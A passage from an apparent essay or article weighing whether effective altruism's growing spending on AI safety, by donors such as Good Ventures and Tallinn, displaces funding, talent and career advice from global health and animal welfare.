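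The evidence doesn't show that spending on AI reduced funding for malaria nets in 2026. It also can't show what Tuna and Moskovitz would have done if they had never worried about AI. Their fortune is finite, and they might have spent some of the AI budget on health or saved it. Tallinn, by contrast, cares mainly about AI and would probably not send his money to GiveWell instead.

Animal welfare is more vulnerable because it has far fewer large donors. In 2024, Good Ventures withdrew from several areas, including work on shrimp, insects and wild animals. But it also dropped the welfare of digital minds, which a donor making room for AI would be unlikely to do. The withdrawal is therefore stronger evidence that relying on one donor is risky than that AI is displacing animal welfare.

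Causes can share donors more easily than staff, because a donor can fund both bed nets and alignment research, while a talented manager can run only one organisation. Each person Rodriguez persuades to leave global health for AI safety is a loss to global health, at least until someone replaces them. The change at 80,000 Hours similarly left other causes with less career advice, and no commitment to GiveWell makes up for that.

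Surveys of members can't settle whether the movement's leaders have imposed AI on everyone else. More than a fifth of respondents had switched to the long-term future or existential risk by 2019, and across several of the movement's surveys, the most involved members have given such causes more weight than newer members have. They may have changed their minds after hearing the arguments, but people who weren't persuaded may also have left, or organisations may have hired those who already agreed. Researchers would have to follow the same members for years, including those who leave, to distinguish between these explanations.

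Mollie Gleiberman, a researcher whose work Ahmed recommends, suspects a more deliberate strategy. She distinguishes a public effective altruism, focused on causes most people find reasonable, from a core that cares about AI and transforming humanity. She thinks the public side helps draw people into the core. Some recruits have had that experience, but the core's interest in AI was hardly secret. Karnofsky publicly named AI a priority in 2016, and 80,000 Hours has ranked it first since that year.

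Governments cut aid in 2025, so donors who choose AI over global health now give up more good. GiveWell says needs have grown since the cuts and expects them to grow further. If spending on a health programme falls by 20 per cent and returns are logarithmic, the next dollar does 25 per cent more good. That increase should matter to a donor who thinks bed nets and AI safety do almost equal good per dollar, but it makes no practical difference to one who thinks AI safety does a hundred times more.

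Ahmed wants the field's leaders to say publicly what the world would lose if they are wrong. They could start with the lives the money could save elsewhere. At GiveWell's average of $5,500 a life, the $1 billion that Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026 would save about 180,000 people through malaria nets. The true number would be lower, because the cost per life would rise as the cheapest gaps were filled. The incidents of 2026 make it more likely that AI is dangerous enough to justify spending the money on safety, but they don't show that the grants will reduce the danger. If the grants fail, people the nets would have saved will have died without making AI any safer.
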